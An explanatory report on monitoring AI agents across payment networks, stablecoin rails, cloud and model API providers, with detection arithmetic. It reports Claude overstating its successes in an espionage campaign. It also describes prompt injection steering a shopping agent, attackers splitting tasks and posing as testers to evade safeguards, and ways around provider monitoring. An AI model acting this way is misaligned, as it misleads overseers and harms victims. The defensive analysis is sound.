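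A trading pause also relies on low prices to attract buyers, and it gives them time to arrive. Other venues lack this remedy, so when a website is overloaded, the requests wait until somebody deals with their source.

A general halt would also do far more damage at a cloud provider than on an exchange. Investors have to wait to trade if a stock exchange closes for 15 minutes, but if a large cloud provider shut down for that long, hospitals, shops and airlines that had nothing to do with the fault would lose the systems they run on. A cloud provider would do better to block only one customer, destination or type of action, but to do that it has to know more about the cause than an exchange does before halting trading.

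## How payment networks check and score agents' purchases

A cardholder's bank can refuse one purchase while letting every other payment through, which is the kind of narrow control a cloud provider would need. The bank relies partly on a fraud score from a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard. Many of the usual signs of fraud become less reliable when an AI agent does the shopping, so Visa, Mastercard and Google have designed ways for an agent to prove its identity, what its customer allowed, or both.

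### One card purchase

Suppose a customer buys a $199 coffee machine from an online shop. The shop may run its own checks, such as whether the delivery address is new. It then passes the payment to its bank, often through a payment processor, and the bank sends the network an authorisation request. The request contains the card number, the amount, the time, and codes for the shop and its type of business, but it normally doesn't list the goods.

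The network calculates a fraud score in a fraction of a second, as the request passes through. The score is based on how the customer usually uses the card and on recent activity at the shop, including payments with other banks' cards. The network then forwards the request and the score to the bank that issued the card. That bank adds its own information, such as the customer's balance and whether she has just changed her phone number, and approves or declines the purchase. If a purchase looks risky, the bank can ask her to confirm it in its app. The money moves a day or two later. If she disputes the purchase, her bank can recover the money from the shop's bank through a chargeback.

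Like the payment system in Project Hertha, the network knows little about each customer but has data from many banks. If a thief tests 500 stolen cards from 60 banks by charging $1 to each at one small shop, a typical bank has records of about eight of the payments, while the network has records of all 500.

### The same purchase by an agent

Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a coffee machine for up to $200 within the next hour, without asking her again. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records her permission in signed statements called mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes the next steps.

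The agent drafts both mandates. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in the customer's digital wallet, then shows her the limits and asks for her approval. The surface must run on ordinary software rather than a language model, so that a malfunctioning or hijacked agent can't misrepresent what she is approving. The approved mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.

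The agent then finds a machine for $199, and the shop signs a checkout that lists it. The agent signs a final version of each mandate with its private key. The payment mandate contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the checkout, so nobody can attach the payment to a different basket.

Next, the company that holds the customer's card details, such as the wallet provider, checks the payment mandate against her limits, as does the network if it takes part. If the payment mandate passes, the agent receives a payment credential to give to the shop, which checks the mandate for the goods. The usual authorisation request then goes to the customer's bank, which can still decline the purchase or ask her to confirm it.

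AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets customers limit the amount, the total budget, the number and frequency of payments, the shops, the cards and the dates. Its worked example has a $200 cap, one permitted shop, a permission that lasts an hour and a purchase of $199. The specification defines the cap in whole cents, but another example gives 100.50. Software that misread such a figure could set a limit a hundred times too high or too low.

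A total budget is harder to enforce than a cap on one payment, because somebody has to add up what the agent has already spent. AP2 forbids an agent to present another mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one. A hijacked agent could ignore that rule, so the companies that check mandates need their own records of what they have accepted.

The strength of the evidence also depends on who signed the original permission. AP2 accepts a signature from the customer or from a trusted agent provider, and in the worked example the key belongs to the provider. When the provider signs, the network has only the provider's word that the customer agreed. An attacker who broke into the provider's systems might be able to sign permissions that no customer gave.

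| Party | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's provider | The customer's request, the web pages the agent read and the mandates | The customer's bank history and the activity of other providers' agents |
| Shop | The goods, price, delivery address and mandate for the goods | The customer's purchases elsewhere |
| Network | The amount, shop and card, activity across banks, and the payment mandate if it takes part in the check | The goods and the customer's request |
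| Customer's bank | Her balance, account history and the network's score | The goods and often the limits she set |

The bank may not know that an agent was involved. The original version of AP2 required the payment mandate to indicate an agent's involvement and whether the customer was present. The current overview says only that the message to the bank "may" include such signals. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (November 2026) described the same gap, where a bank knows what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

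This division of information protects the customer's privacy, since her bank generally doesn't need to know what she buys. But it also makes it harder to detect a purchase that doesn't match her request, because no single company has all the evidence. AP2's designers say an automatic way to retrieve the mandate for the goods from the payment's transaction number would help, but they have not yet specified one.

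### Visa, Mastercard and Google compared

| | Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Mastercard's Agent Pay | Google's AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Helps a shop recognise an approved agent | Registers agents and gives them card tokens | Records what the customer allowed |
| Who vouches for the agent | Visa | Mastercard | The customer or the agent's provider |
| Spending limits | Not part of the signature check | Controls on the token, and limits that the customer signs | Limits in the mandate |
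| Announced | October 2025 | April 2025, with a framework for shops in October 2025 | September 2025, with version 0.2 in April 2026 |

Visa and Mastercard both build on signed web requests and also approve agents themselves. Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), each signature works only on one shop's website and indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying. A timestamp and a session identifier make a copied signature harder to reuse. The shop, or the company that delivers its web pages, checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* mentions further signatures that help the shop recognise the customer and take payment.

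Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before the agent can pay, according to *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025). The agent then receives a token, a substitute for the card number, which it can enter in a shop's existing payment form. Shops that connect to agents more closely can also receive data on the basket's contents, the spending limit and how long the permission lasts.

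Mastercard and Google have developed a format for recording the customer's permission that is compatible with AP2. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), which was still a draft in April, links three signed records. The first, signed by the card's provider, identifies the customer and is valid for about a year. The customer signs the second, which gives the agent permission to buy and is valid for between one and 30 days if she won't be present for the purchase. The agent signs the third, which covers the final purchase and is valid for about five minutes. One half of this record is for the network and the other is for the shop.

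Under this format, software can check the amount and the shop, but product names, brands, colours and sizes are included only for information. If the customer asks for a red coffee machine and the agent buys a black one from a permitted shop for $199, the purchase can pass every automatic check.

Registration should also help a network detect faults that affect many customers. Suppose 3,000 customers of one agent service each buy the same $190 case of printer ink because the agent misread a price. A single bank might handle only 20 of these purchases, all within the customers' limits. The network could sort purchases by agent service, notice the sudden increase and ask the service to investigate. It could also withdraw its approval of the agent, which would work like a kill switch.

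The three designs are now converging. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, began to develop standards for agents' payments based on AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group writing the standards. The August 2026 version of UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol, also includes AP2 mandates as an option, but they apply only if both the shop and the agent's platform support them.

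Agents still make few purchases. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected to double that number within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). But Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, expected agents' purchases to remain "very small" compared with Visa's business over the next year, according to Hobart-Williams's *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026). Visa did not disclose how many of its 281 billion transactions that year came from agents.

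Hobart-Williams also cites an estimate, which Mastercard quoted in July, that agents were involved in 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and 0.2% of their value. The average purchase involving an agent was therefore worth about half as much as the average online purchase. Breeden said in June that people were still completing most transactions themselves, so in some of these purchases the agent may have found the product and the customer paid for it.

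### Why agents confuse fraud scores

Shops and banks have spent decades learning to block purchases that don't appear to be made by a human. Forestell (2025), in *From bot to buyer*, concedes that agents often set off the systems that do this.

| Pattern | Why it suggests fraud | Why an honest agent might do it |
|---|---|---|
| A checkout that takes two seconds | Criminals' bots test stolen cards at this speed | Software fills in the form |
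| A purchase at 3 a.m. | The cardholder is usually asleep | The price has just dropped |
| Many cards used from one internet address | One thief may have many stolen cards | Many customers' agents run on the same cloud servers |
| Many similar purchases within minutes | Thieves buy goods that are easy to resell | Agents on the same model choose the same product |

The shop or its processor is usually best placed to notice a fast checkout or a shared address. The network can more easily notice odd hours and similar purchases, because authorisation requests include times and amounts.

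Honest agents also make fraud by people harder to detect. Suppose that one in 1,000 online purchases is fraudulent, and that 10% of fraudulent purchases but only 1% of honest ones take place between 2 and 5 a.m. Of a million purchases, 100 fraudulent and 9,990 honest ones would take place in those hours, so about one night-time purchase in 100 would be fraudulent. If agents raised the share of honest purchases made at night to 5%, the number of honest night-time purchases would rise to 49,950, and only about one night-time purchase in 500 would be fraudulent.

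An outdated fraud model would wrongly flag many of the agents' extra purchases as suspicious. An updated model would flag fewer of them, but a thief using a stolen card at 3 a.m. would also stand out less. The network can avoid much of this trade-off if it knows which purchases come from agents, because it can then judge people and agents against separate patterns.

Simply relaxing the filters would be risky. Visa recorded a 25% increase in transactions by malicious bots over six months in 2025, and 40% in the United States, according to Forestell. The payments company Eco reports that Mastercard's fraud score now factors in the agent's identity, how its session began and how recently the customer gave consent. Eco is describing another company's system and gives no evidence that these additions have improved detection.

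### Stolen agents, misled agents and bad instructions

An attacker who steals an agent's private key can sign purchases that look genuine. The customer's limits still apply, so in the coffee machine example the thief could spend at most $200, and only within the hour. Someone who takes over the customer's account with the agent's provider might be able to create new permissions, unless each one requires her fingerprint. The network has a reasonable chance of noticing either theft because it resembles ordinary card fraud. The thief may buy gift cards from shops the customer has never used, and probably does the same with other people's agents.

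A misled agent is harder for the network to detect. Suppose a web page contains hidden text that directs shopping agents to a fake shop, and an agent pays it $199. The agent, the permission and the amount are all genuine. If the customer had allowed only one named shop, the payment would fail the check. Otherwise the network's best clue is the shop's history. It may have opened last week and already taken 900 payments, nearly all from agents. The network might find that pattern before any bank could, but probably not before some customers had lost money. The agent's provider could confirm the cause by finding the hidden text in its records.

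The network is least likely to notice a problem when an agent faithfully carries out a bad instruction. If a customer types "buy 20 coffee machines" when she means two, or a swindler persuades her to order gift cards, the mandate correctly records her consent. Her bank might ask her to confirm an unusually large total, but she may confirm it if she still believes the swindler. The agent's provider has her exact words and could ask whether she meant 20.

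### Stablecoin payments between agents

Agents can also pay without cards, using stablecoins, digital tokens that aim to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. A blockchain, a shared public ledger, records each transfer. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase developed a protocol called x402 that attaches such payments to ordinary web requests. For example, an agent might request hotel prices from a data service and receive the web's "payment required" code, 402, with a fee of five cents for the data. The agent signs a transfer and repeats the request, and the service checks the payment and sends the data. The seller may also be an agent that buys data from others.

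Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, expects agents to try such payments first in decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain do some of the work of banks and exchanges. There, software can control an address and pay from it without opening a bank account or passing a bank's identity checks. No bank has to approve the payment, and the buyer has no right to a chargeback.

Suppose an agent gets stuck in a loop and buys the same five-cent price list 40,000 times overnight, which costs its owner $2,000. Each payment is valid, and the blockchain has no central operator to refuse the next one. Several companies around the blockchain could still help.

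| Who could watch | What it has | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet provider | All payments from the wallets it runs | Refuse to sign payments above a limit |
| Company that processes x402 payments for a seller | The payments it checks and submits | Decline to submit a payment |
| Stablecoin's issuer | Every transfer of its coin on the blockchain | Freeze an address, in the case of the largest coins |
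| Cryptocurrency exchange | The identity of customers who convert coins into ordinary money | Block a withdrawal |
| Blockchain analysts | The public record of transfers between addresses | Warn the other parties |

The wallet provider is best placed to stop a payment because it can act before the money leaves. But an owner can run a wallet on their own computer without a provider, and then only the software's own limits can stop a payment. The issuer can freeze the money only after the transfer, and a freeze doesn't automatically return it. Analysts can find the 40,000 payments on the ledger, but it doesn't show who owns the address or whether the agent meant to buy 40,000 price lists.

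Errors by agents and attacks on them can be expensive. Stein cites cases in which criminals manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. His study also included a trial with British financial authorities to track the payment tools available to agents. Regulators could use such tracking to spot a risky type of tool becoming popular, but it can't detect individual bad payments.

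Visa is working with Coinbase to make Visa's agentic shopping protocol compatible with x402, according to ETCentric's *Visa Intros Agentic Shopping Protocol as AI Shopping Surges*. Compatibility could help a seller identify the agent behind a stablecoin payment, but it would not by itself create a right to a refund.

### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

Existing rules cover some cases. If a stranger steals a card and uses it through an agent, the purchase is unauthorised, and American law limits a credit cardholder's liability to $50. If an item never arrives, the customer can dispute the payment whether or not an agent ordered it. If the agent bought the wrong item, a customer in the EU can usually return it within 14 days, as with most online purchases. An American customer generally depends on the shop's returns policy.

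It is much less clear who pays when a customer's own agent exceeds its permission. In October, Bramwell (2026) described the legal protections as murky in *Can You Get Your Money Back*. For American credit cards, who pays depends partly on whether whoever used the card had "apparent authority", and a shop could argue that an agent with the customer's card details had it.

Customers could be worse off with a debit card. Under official American guidance, customers who give someone their card are fully liable if that person exceeds their permission, until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The guidance uses relatives and co-workers as examples, and it is unclear whether it covers software. If it does, a customer whose agent spent $2,000 instead of $200 could lose more than a customer whose card was stolen.

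Signed limits would make this case easier to judge. A $2,000 payment under a $200 mandate plainly exceeds the permission, and at least one company must have skipped a check or done it badly. But the AP2 and Verifiable Intent specifications don't cover how to resolve disputes. They provide evidence, and the card networks, lawmakers and courts have to decide who bears the loss.

A mistake within the limits is harder still to dispute, because the mandate supports the shop's case. It proves that the customer allowed a $199 purchase, but the evidence that she asked for a different machine may exist only in her conversation with the agent. The agent's provider holds that record and may not want to produce it if the provider could be liable. Rules on liability would therefore need to give customers and their banks access to the conversation.

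Regulators have only begun to address these questions. Breeden listed consent, disputes and liability among the main issues for agents' payments, and said that the British Treasury planned to consult on how payment regulation should adapt.

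## What cloud and model API providers can see

An agent has to send its conversation with the customer to its model to get each answer. If the model runs behind an API, the API provider therefore receives the conversation, which could settle a dispute over a mistaken purchase. A cloud provider that hosts the agent usually can't read the conversation, but it has records of the agent's computing use and traffic. Contracts and encryption limit what each provider can examine, and an agent can run without either provider.

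### Signals by layer

The travel company's agent, which overloads a hotel chain's website from a rented server, leaves traces in five layers if it uses a commercial model through an API.

| Layer | Who has the data | What the data would contain in the example | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and billing | Cloud provider and API provider, each for its own service | The company's name, payment card and spending | False identities, resellers and stolen credentials |
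| Computing use | Cloud provider | A server that is busy all night | Moving the work to the company's own machines |
| Network traffic | Cloud provider | Thousands of requests a second to one address | Encryption hides the contents, and relays can hide the destination |
| Tool calls | API provider, and the operator of each outside tool | The model's requests to open web pages | Scripts that run without consulting the model |
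| Prompts and outputs | API provider | The instruction to finish the price list quickly | Private deployment and no-retention contracts |

To open a web page, a model writes a request that the agent's software carries out, and the page's contents go back to the model in the next prompt. The API provider therefore receives a running record of the agent's work. But if the model writes a short program that downloads 100,000 pages, the API provider receives the program and then nothing until the agent reports back. The download requests would appear only in the cloud provider's traffic records.

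Encryption mainly limits the cloud provider, which can see the destination, time and size of each transfer but not the text. In principle the provider could read the memory of a machine it rents out, though its contracts generally restrict this. Some customers pay for confidential computing, in which the processor keeps the memory encrypted even from the machine's operator.

Private deployment limits what a model's developer can see. Many businesses use a commercial model through a large cloud company that hosts a copy of it, and the developer usually doesn't receive their prompts. Under a no-retention contract, the provider receives the prompts but deletes them once the model has answered. An automatic filter can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't go back over earlier requests to see whether a suspicious one was part of a series.

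### From a flagged request to a ban

The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) show how an API provider handles misuse from the first warning onward. The process starts with classifiers, programs that score requests for signs of misuse. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that aimed to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic still investigated further because the work was to take place at a military institute.

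The request led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform used a no-retention service to hide the contents of their requests, but its developers had used Claude through other accounts that this arrangement didn't cover. That probably helped Anthropic work out what the platform was for. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm.

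Many harmful projects consist of requests that contain nothing a classifier should block. In April 2026, an app studio based in China used Claude to chat with at least 25,000 people in two weeks through more than 4,700 invented dating profiles. The studio advertised its service as fully human. Its instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and according to Anthropic, no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money.

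A provider has to link accounts to find such projects. Anthropic uses metadata, such as where requests come from, to try to attribute groups of accounts to one organisation. Its largest case concerned distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic attributes the campaign to Alibaba and reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 850 exchanges per account, or one every 100 seconds. A single busy coding agent could produce that much, but the total across the accounts was extraordinary, and only the provider could calculate it.

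Anthropic competes with Alibaba, so it has a stake in this accusation. But CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that in the same week, three US security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of systematically copying American models.

Human investigators then read whatever conversations the provider has kept and try to work out who is behind the accounts and what they want. Anthropic used both automatic safeguards and investigators to find the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

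A ban takes effect quickly but may not last. The operator of the scientists' platform returned within days and later used subscriptions under new identities. After Anthropic banned a pool of accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool. Anthropic can now require customers to verify their identity if it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail.

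Stolen API keys defeat much of this process. An API key is the password a customer's software uses, so a thief's requests arrive under an honest customer's name. One politically motivated hacker used only stolen keys for a month and mixed the requests with those of the rightful owners. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks.

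In these cases the provider has the evidence but may not recognise it. Suppose a thief uses a marketing firm's key to scan other companies' servers. The provider has the thief's prompts, but it may not know that the firm has no security team to send them. The firm would immediately see that the prompts weren't its own, but it may have noticed only a larger bill. The provider could send customers a short description of any new kind of activity on their accounts and ask whether it is theirs.

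### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers owned the agents, so better monitoring by the owner would not have protected the targeted organisations.

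The group had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After a person entered a target, the framework split the operation into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one sequence in the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

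Anthropic writes that the attack's "sustained nature" eventually triggered detection, but does not identify the alarm or say how long the group had been active by then. Other patterns, visible only across multiple requests, helped establish that an agent was doing the work. At its busiest, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Claude also received far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

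The inquiry took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Immediate bans limit the damage but can alert the attackers before investigators have found all their accounts. Anthropic published its report in November, about two months after it detected the campaign. The report doesn't give the dates of its warnings, so outsiders can't judge how much harm they prevented.

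Critics objected most to the lack of technical evidence. Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, which other organisations can search for in their own records. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* calls these indicators the main omission. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint and added that existing tools could detect the techniques described, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, wanted to know how often people had to step in and which tasks AI had really sped up.

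Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had privately shared indicators with technology firms and research labs. He also said that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part, and that the operation would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

The missing indicators made the report less useful to potential victims, but they don't cast much doubt on Anthropic's ability to detect the campaign. A more important limitation for surveillance is that Anthropic had only Claude's account of the attacks. Claude often exaggerated its successes and sometimes reported login details that didn't work. An API provider that relied on an agent's own reports would overcount the break-ins, and would need the victims' records to find out which ones happened.

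### Google's and OpenAI's reports of 2026

Google found similar misuse of its Gemini models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways to exploit them. It also describes PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones that works as a small agent. The program sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and taps where Gemini's reply indicates. Google disabled the assets connected with the program.

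Some groups pool accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI behind a single relay, so each provider sees only part of the activity. Google recommends that providers analyse network data associated with such relays. In a report on detecting AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) cite an intrusion into Mexican government and water systems in which the attackers used both OpenAI's models and Claude.

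A provider can occasionally recognise the work of another company's model. Google found a program that exploited an unknown flaw to get past two-factor login. Because the code contained textbook explanations and an invented severity score, Google concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped write it, though it doesn't believe the model was Gemini. Google worked with the affected software's developer to disrupt the planned attack, but the code alone wasn't enough to identify the account that had produced it.

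OpenAI's comparable reports mostly concern people who used ChatGPT for covert propaganda, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that such activity is seldom limited to one platform. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), investigators matched text and images from banned accounts with posts on X. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake think tank.

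In October OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a different Russian operation in Latin America. The operators had mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to produce propaganda, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports gave OpenAI a description of the campaign, but the operators had good reason to exaggerate their success in them.

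These reports prove that API providers can catch some organised misuse, but not what proportion, since the companies choose which cases to publish.

None of these reports describes a provider noticing that honest customers' agents were making the same mistake, though a provider could be the first to notice. If 1,800 of the 2,000 savers' agents used one company's model, that company would receive the same false news report 1,800 times within a minute, followed each time by a decision to sell. It would see both the pattern and its likely cause. But classifiers look for forbidden requests, and selling a share isn't one. The provider would need a different detector, one that looks for sudden agreement among unrelated customers.

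### Google's anomaly detection for hosted agents

Cloud companies have begun to sell detection tools designed for agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service with three layers. The first uses fast statistical models to flag unusual sessions. The second analyzes those sessions more slowly and gives a verdict with a plain-language explanation. The third examines individual tool calls and their settings.

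The building firm whose agent paid a supplier eleven times might want this service. Google lists endless loops and repeated retries among the faults it detects. The first layer might flag the session with eleven payments, the second might link them to the bank's slow reply, and the third could show that the amount and recipient were always the same. But the service relies on the agent's own logs, so it would miss the repeat payments if the fault that kept them out of the firm's records also kept them out of the logs.

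All of this description comes from Google, which sells the service. Google claims that the service can distinguish complex business logic from unauthorised action in near real time, but the overview includes no figures for how many faults the service finds or how many harmless sessions it flags. The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down but also can't block an action before it happens.

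The service covers few agents. An agent has to run on Google's platform, use Google's development kit for Python and keep its logs, including prompts and answers, in the United States. Customers must apply for access and then switch the service on for each agent. Google calls every eligible agent "monitored", even if the owner hasn't switched on the analysis.

A related service can work without reading prompts. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a process that monitors which programs run in an agent's environment. It looks for activity such as attempts to escape that environment or cryptocurrency mining, which ROME's developers discovered through a firewall. The process can take up to a minute to start, and most of the detectors are still in preview. Google discards the data it collects this way unless it finds an incident. A companion detector uses logs to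 catch agents that scan other machines for openings, and rates this low severity by default.

Both services report to the customer through Google's security console, so they help an owner who wants to know about a problem but do little for a third party. An alert about the travel company's agent would go to the travel company, not the hotel. Google can suspend customers who break its rules, but these products don't do that.

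### Traces beyond a single provider

Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that no single observer will be able to reliably detect cyberattacks by agents, because an attack can be spread over several models and platforms and because agents can adapt. A conventional computer worm does the same thing on every machine, so once defenders identify it, they can block it everywhere. An agent can write new code for each target and blend in with the legitimate agents already on a network.

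Agents that run on the same model may nevertheless share habits, as they did in the trading experiments. They might write different code for each target but still prefer the same kinds of domain names or the same cloud company. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) rate such habits as moderately useful for detection. They looked for public evidence of AI systems operating outside human control and interviewed 14 experts, mostly from security and AI. They identified 12 kinds of trace and gave the lowest rating to round-the-clock activity at inhuman speed, because it is easy to mimic.

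Bollinger and colleagues put most confidence in what they call the inference chokepoint. An agent that uses a leading model has to contact one of a small number of providers every time it needs to reason, so a machine that suddenly starts exchanging data with a model provider may be running an unauthorised agent. PROMPTSPY, for example, has to query Gemini to navigate a phone.

Bollinger and colleagues write that outsiders can watch the chokepoint without privileged access, but they also acknowledge that cloud and API providers hold the relevant traces. An outsider can look up who owns an internet address but can't normally record the traffic between two private machines. A company can record traffic on its own network, and a cloud provider can do so for its customers. Bollinger and colleagues have not tested their methods on confirmed cases because they know of none. They also expect less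 evidence to be visible from outside as agents move from the cloud to local machines.

### Verifying customers and reporting large computing jobs

Governments could require cloud providers to collect more information about who their customers are. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues proposed that providers keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules. They argued that a provider can do much of this without reading customers' data. Billing records and technical measurements can indicate how much computing a job has used and whether the customer is training a large model or running one.

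The US Commerce Department published a draft rule along these lines in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, including the ultimate owners of corporate customers, and to make sure that foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. This reporting requirement was based on President Biden's executive order on AI, which used a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations.

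A threshold of that size would not catch an agent. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it processes. Suppose an agent's model uses 100 billion parameters and processes a billion tokens a day, which is a very heavy load. The number of operations per day is

2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 2 × 10²⁰

At that rate, the agent would take almost 1,400 years to reach 10²⁶. The government would have learned from the reports who was building powerful models, but not whose agents were misbehaving.

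The identity checks would have been more relevant, because they would have applied whatever the customer did with the machines. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The identity checks also rested on a separate order from 2021, but the department does not appear to have finalized them by late 2026 either. The remaining measures are mostly voluntary, such as Anthropic's checks on suspicious accounts. Anthropic also argues that providers should offer the most sensitive biological abilities only to verified users and keep some data about what those users do.

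Even a strict rule on identity verification would leave gaps, because verification makes it harder to open thousands of false accounts but can't show who is using a genuine one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used an application that a cloud provider's legitimate customer had left open, so an identity check would have led investigators to the wrong company.

### Open-weight models on private hardware

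Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement, and the developer can't withdraw a copy or block a user. Where the copy runs determines what the venues can still record.

A company that offers the model through its own API receives the prompts and can check them as Anthropic does. If the agent's owner rents processors from a cloud provider and runs the model on them, the provider has the billing, computing and traffic records but normally not the prompts. If the owner runs the model on private hardware, no API provider or cloud provider is involved. Small models run on an ordinary laptop, while the largest need several expensive processors.

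Some users already choose models by their safeguards. The scientists' platform that Anthropic investigated sent another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic also reports that employees of Zhipu, a Chinese developer, switched from Anthropic's best-protected public model to models with weaker safeguards. Better detection by API providers could therefore push the most careful attackers further, to private copies of models that the providers can't monitor.

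Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found it odd that Chinese state hackers used Claude when they could have built something privately, and wondered whether they had wanted to be noticed. OpenAI also couldn't explain why Chinese propagandists had used ChatGPT, since China's strategy for such operations favours open-weight models on local machines. If other groups follow that strategy, they won't appear in any API provider's report.

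An agent on private hardware still has to use other people's systems for most of what it does.

| What the agent does | Who still has a record |
|---|---|
| Trades shares | The broker and the exchange |
| Pays for goods by card | The shop, the card network and the banks |
| Overloads or breaks into a website | The website's operator and the company that hosts it |
| Rents servers for an attack | The cloud provider |
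| Sends large amounts of data | The owner's internet provider, which can measure the volume |
| Searches downloaded software for flaws | Nobody outside |

These venues have neither the agent's prompts nor, in most cases, the name of its model, so they have to judge it by its actions. This changes little for a stock exchange, which never had the prompts. It matters more for a website under attack, which has no API provider to ask whose agent it was.

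Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend agent honeypots, decoy systems that attract attacking agents and record what they do. A decoy works the same way whether the agent's model runs in a large data centre or in somebody's basement. Defenders can learn from it how such agents behave, but only if an agent attacks it. If an agent works only on files its owner already has, neither a decoy nor a venue can record anything until the owner uses the results.

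## False alarms, evasion and sharing between venues

A venue that judges agents only by their actions will sometimes flag a harmless one. Harmful agents are probably rare, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Evidence from a second venue would remove many of these false alarms, but only if the venues can tell they are dealing with the same agent and can legally share data about it.

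### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a payment network serves a million agents, of which 100 are misbehaving. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones (0.1% of 999,900), so only one alert in 12 is right. In general, the share of alerts that are right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of agents that misbehave, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless agents that it wrongly flags.

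| Misbehaving agents per million | Share caught | Harmless agents wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |

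Because there are 9,999 harmless agents for every harmful one, raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% changes the result only slightly, while a tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate changes it a lot. If an analyst needs 20 minutes per alert, the detector in the first row creates about 360 hours of work each time it runs. A network that skipped the review and blocked every flagged agent would block 11 harmless agents for each harmful one.

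Suppose the same agents all run at one cloud provider, whose own detector is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes. Counting only the agents that both detectors flag would catch 81 of the misbehaving agents and only about one harmless agent, but 19 misbehaving agents would escape instead of 10. Even a poor second signal is useful. A detector that catches 80% and wrongly flags 5% would be useless by itself because it would raise 50,000 false alarms. Applied only to the agents that the network has already flagged, it would leave 72 true alerts and 50 false ones.

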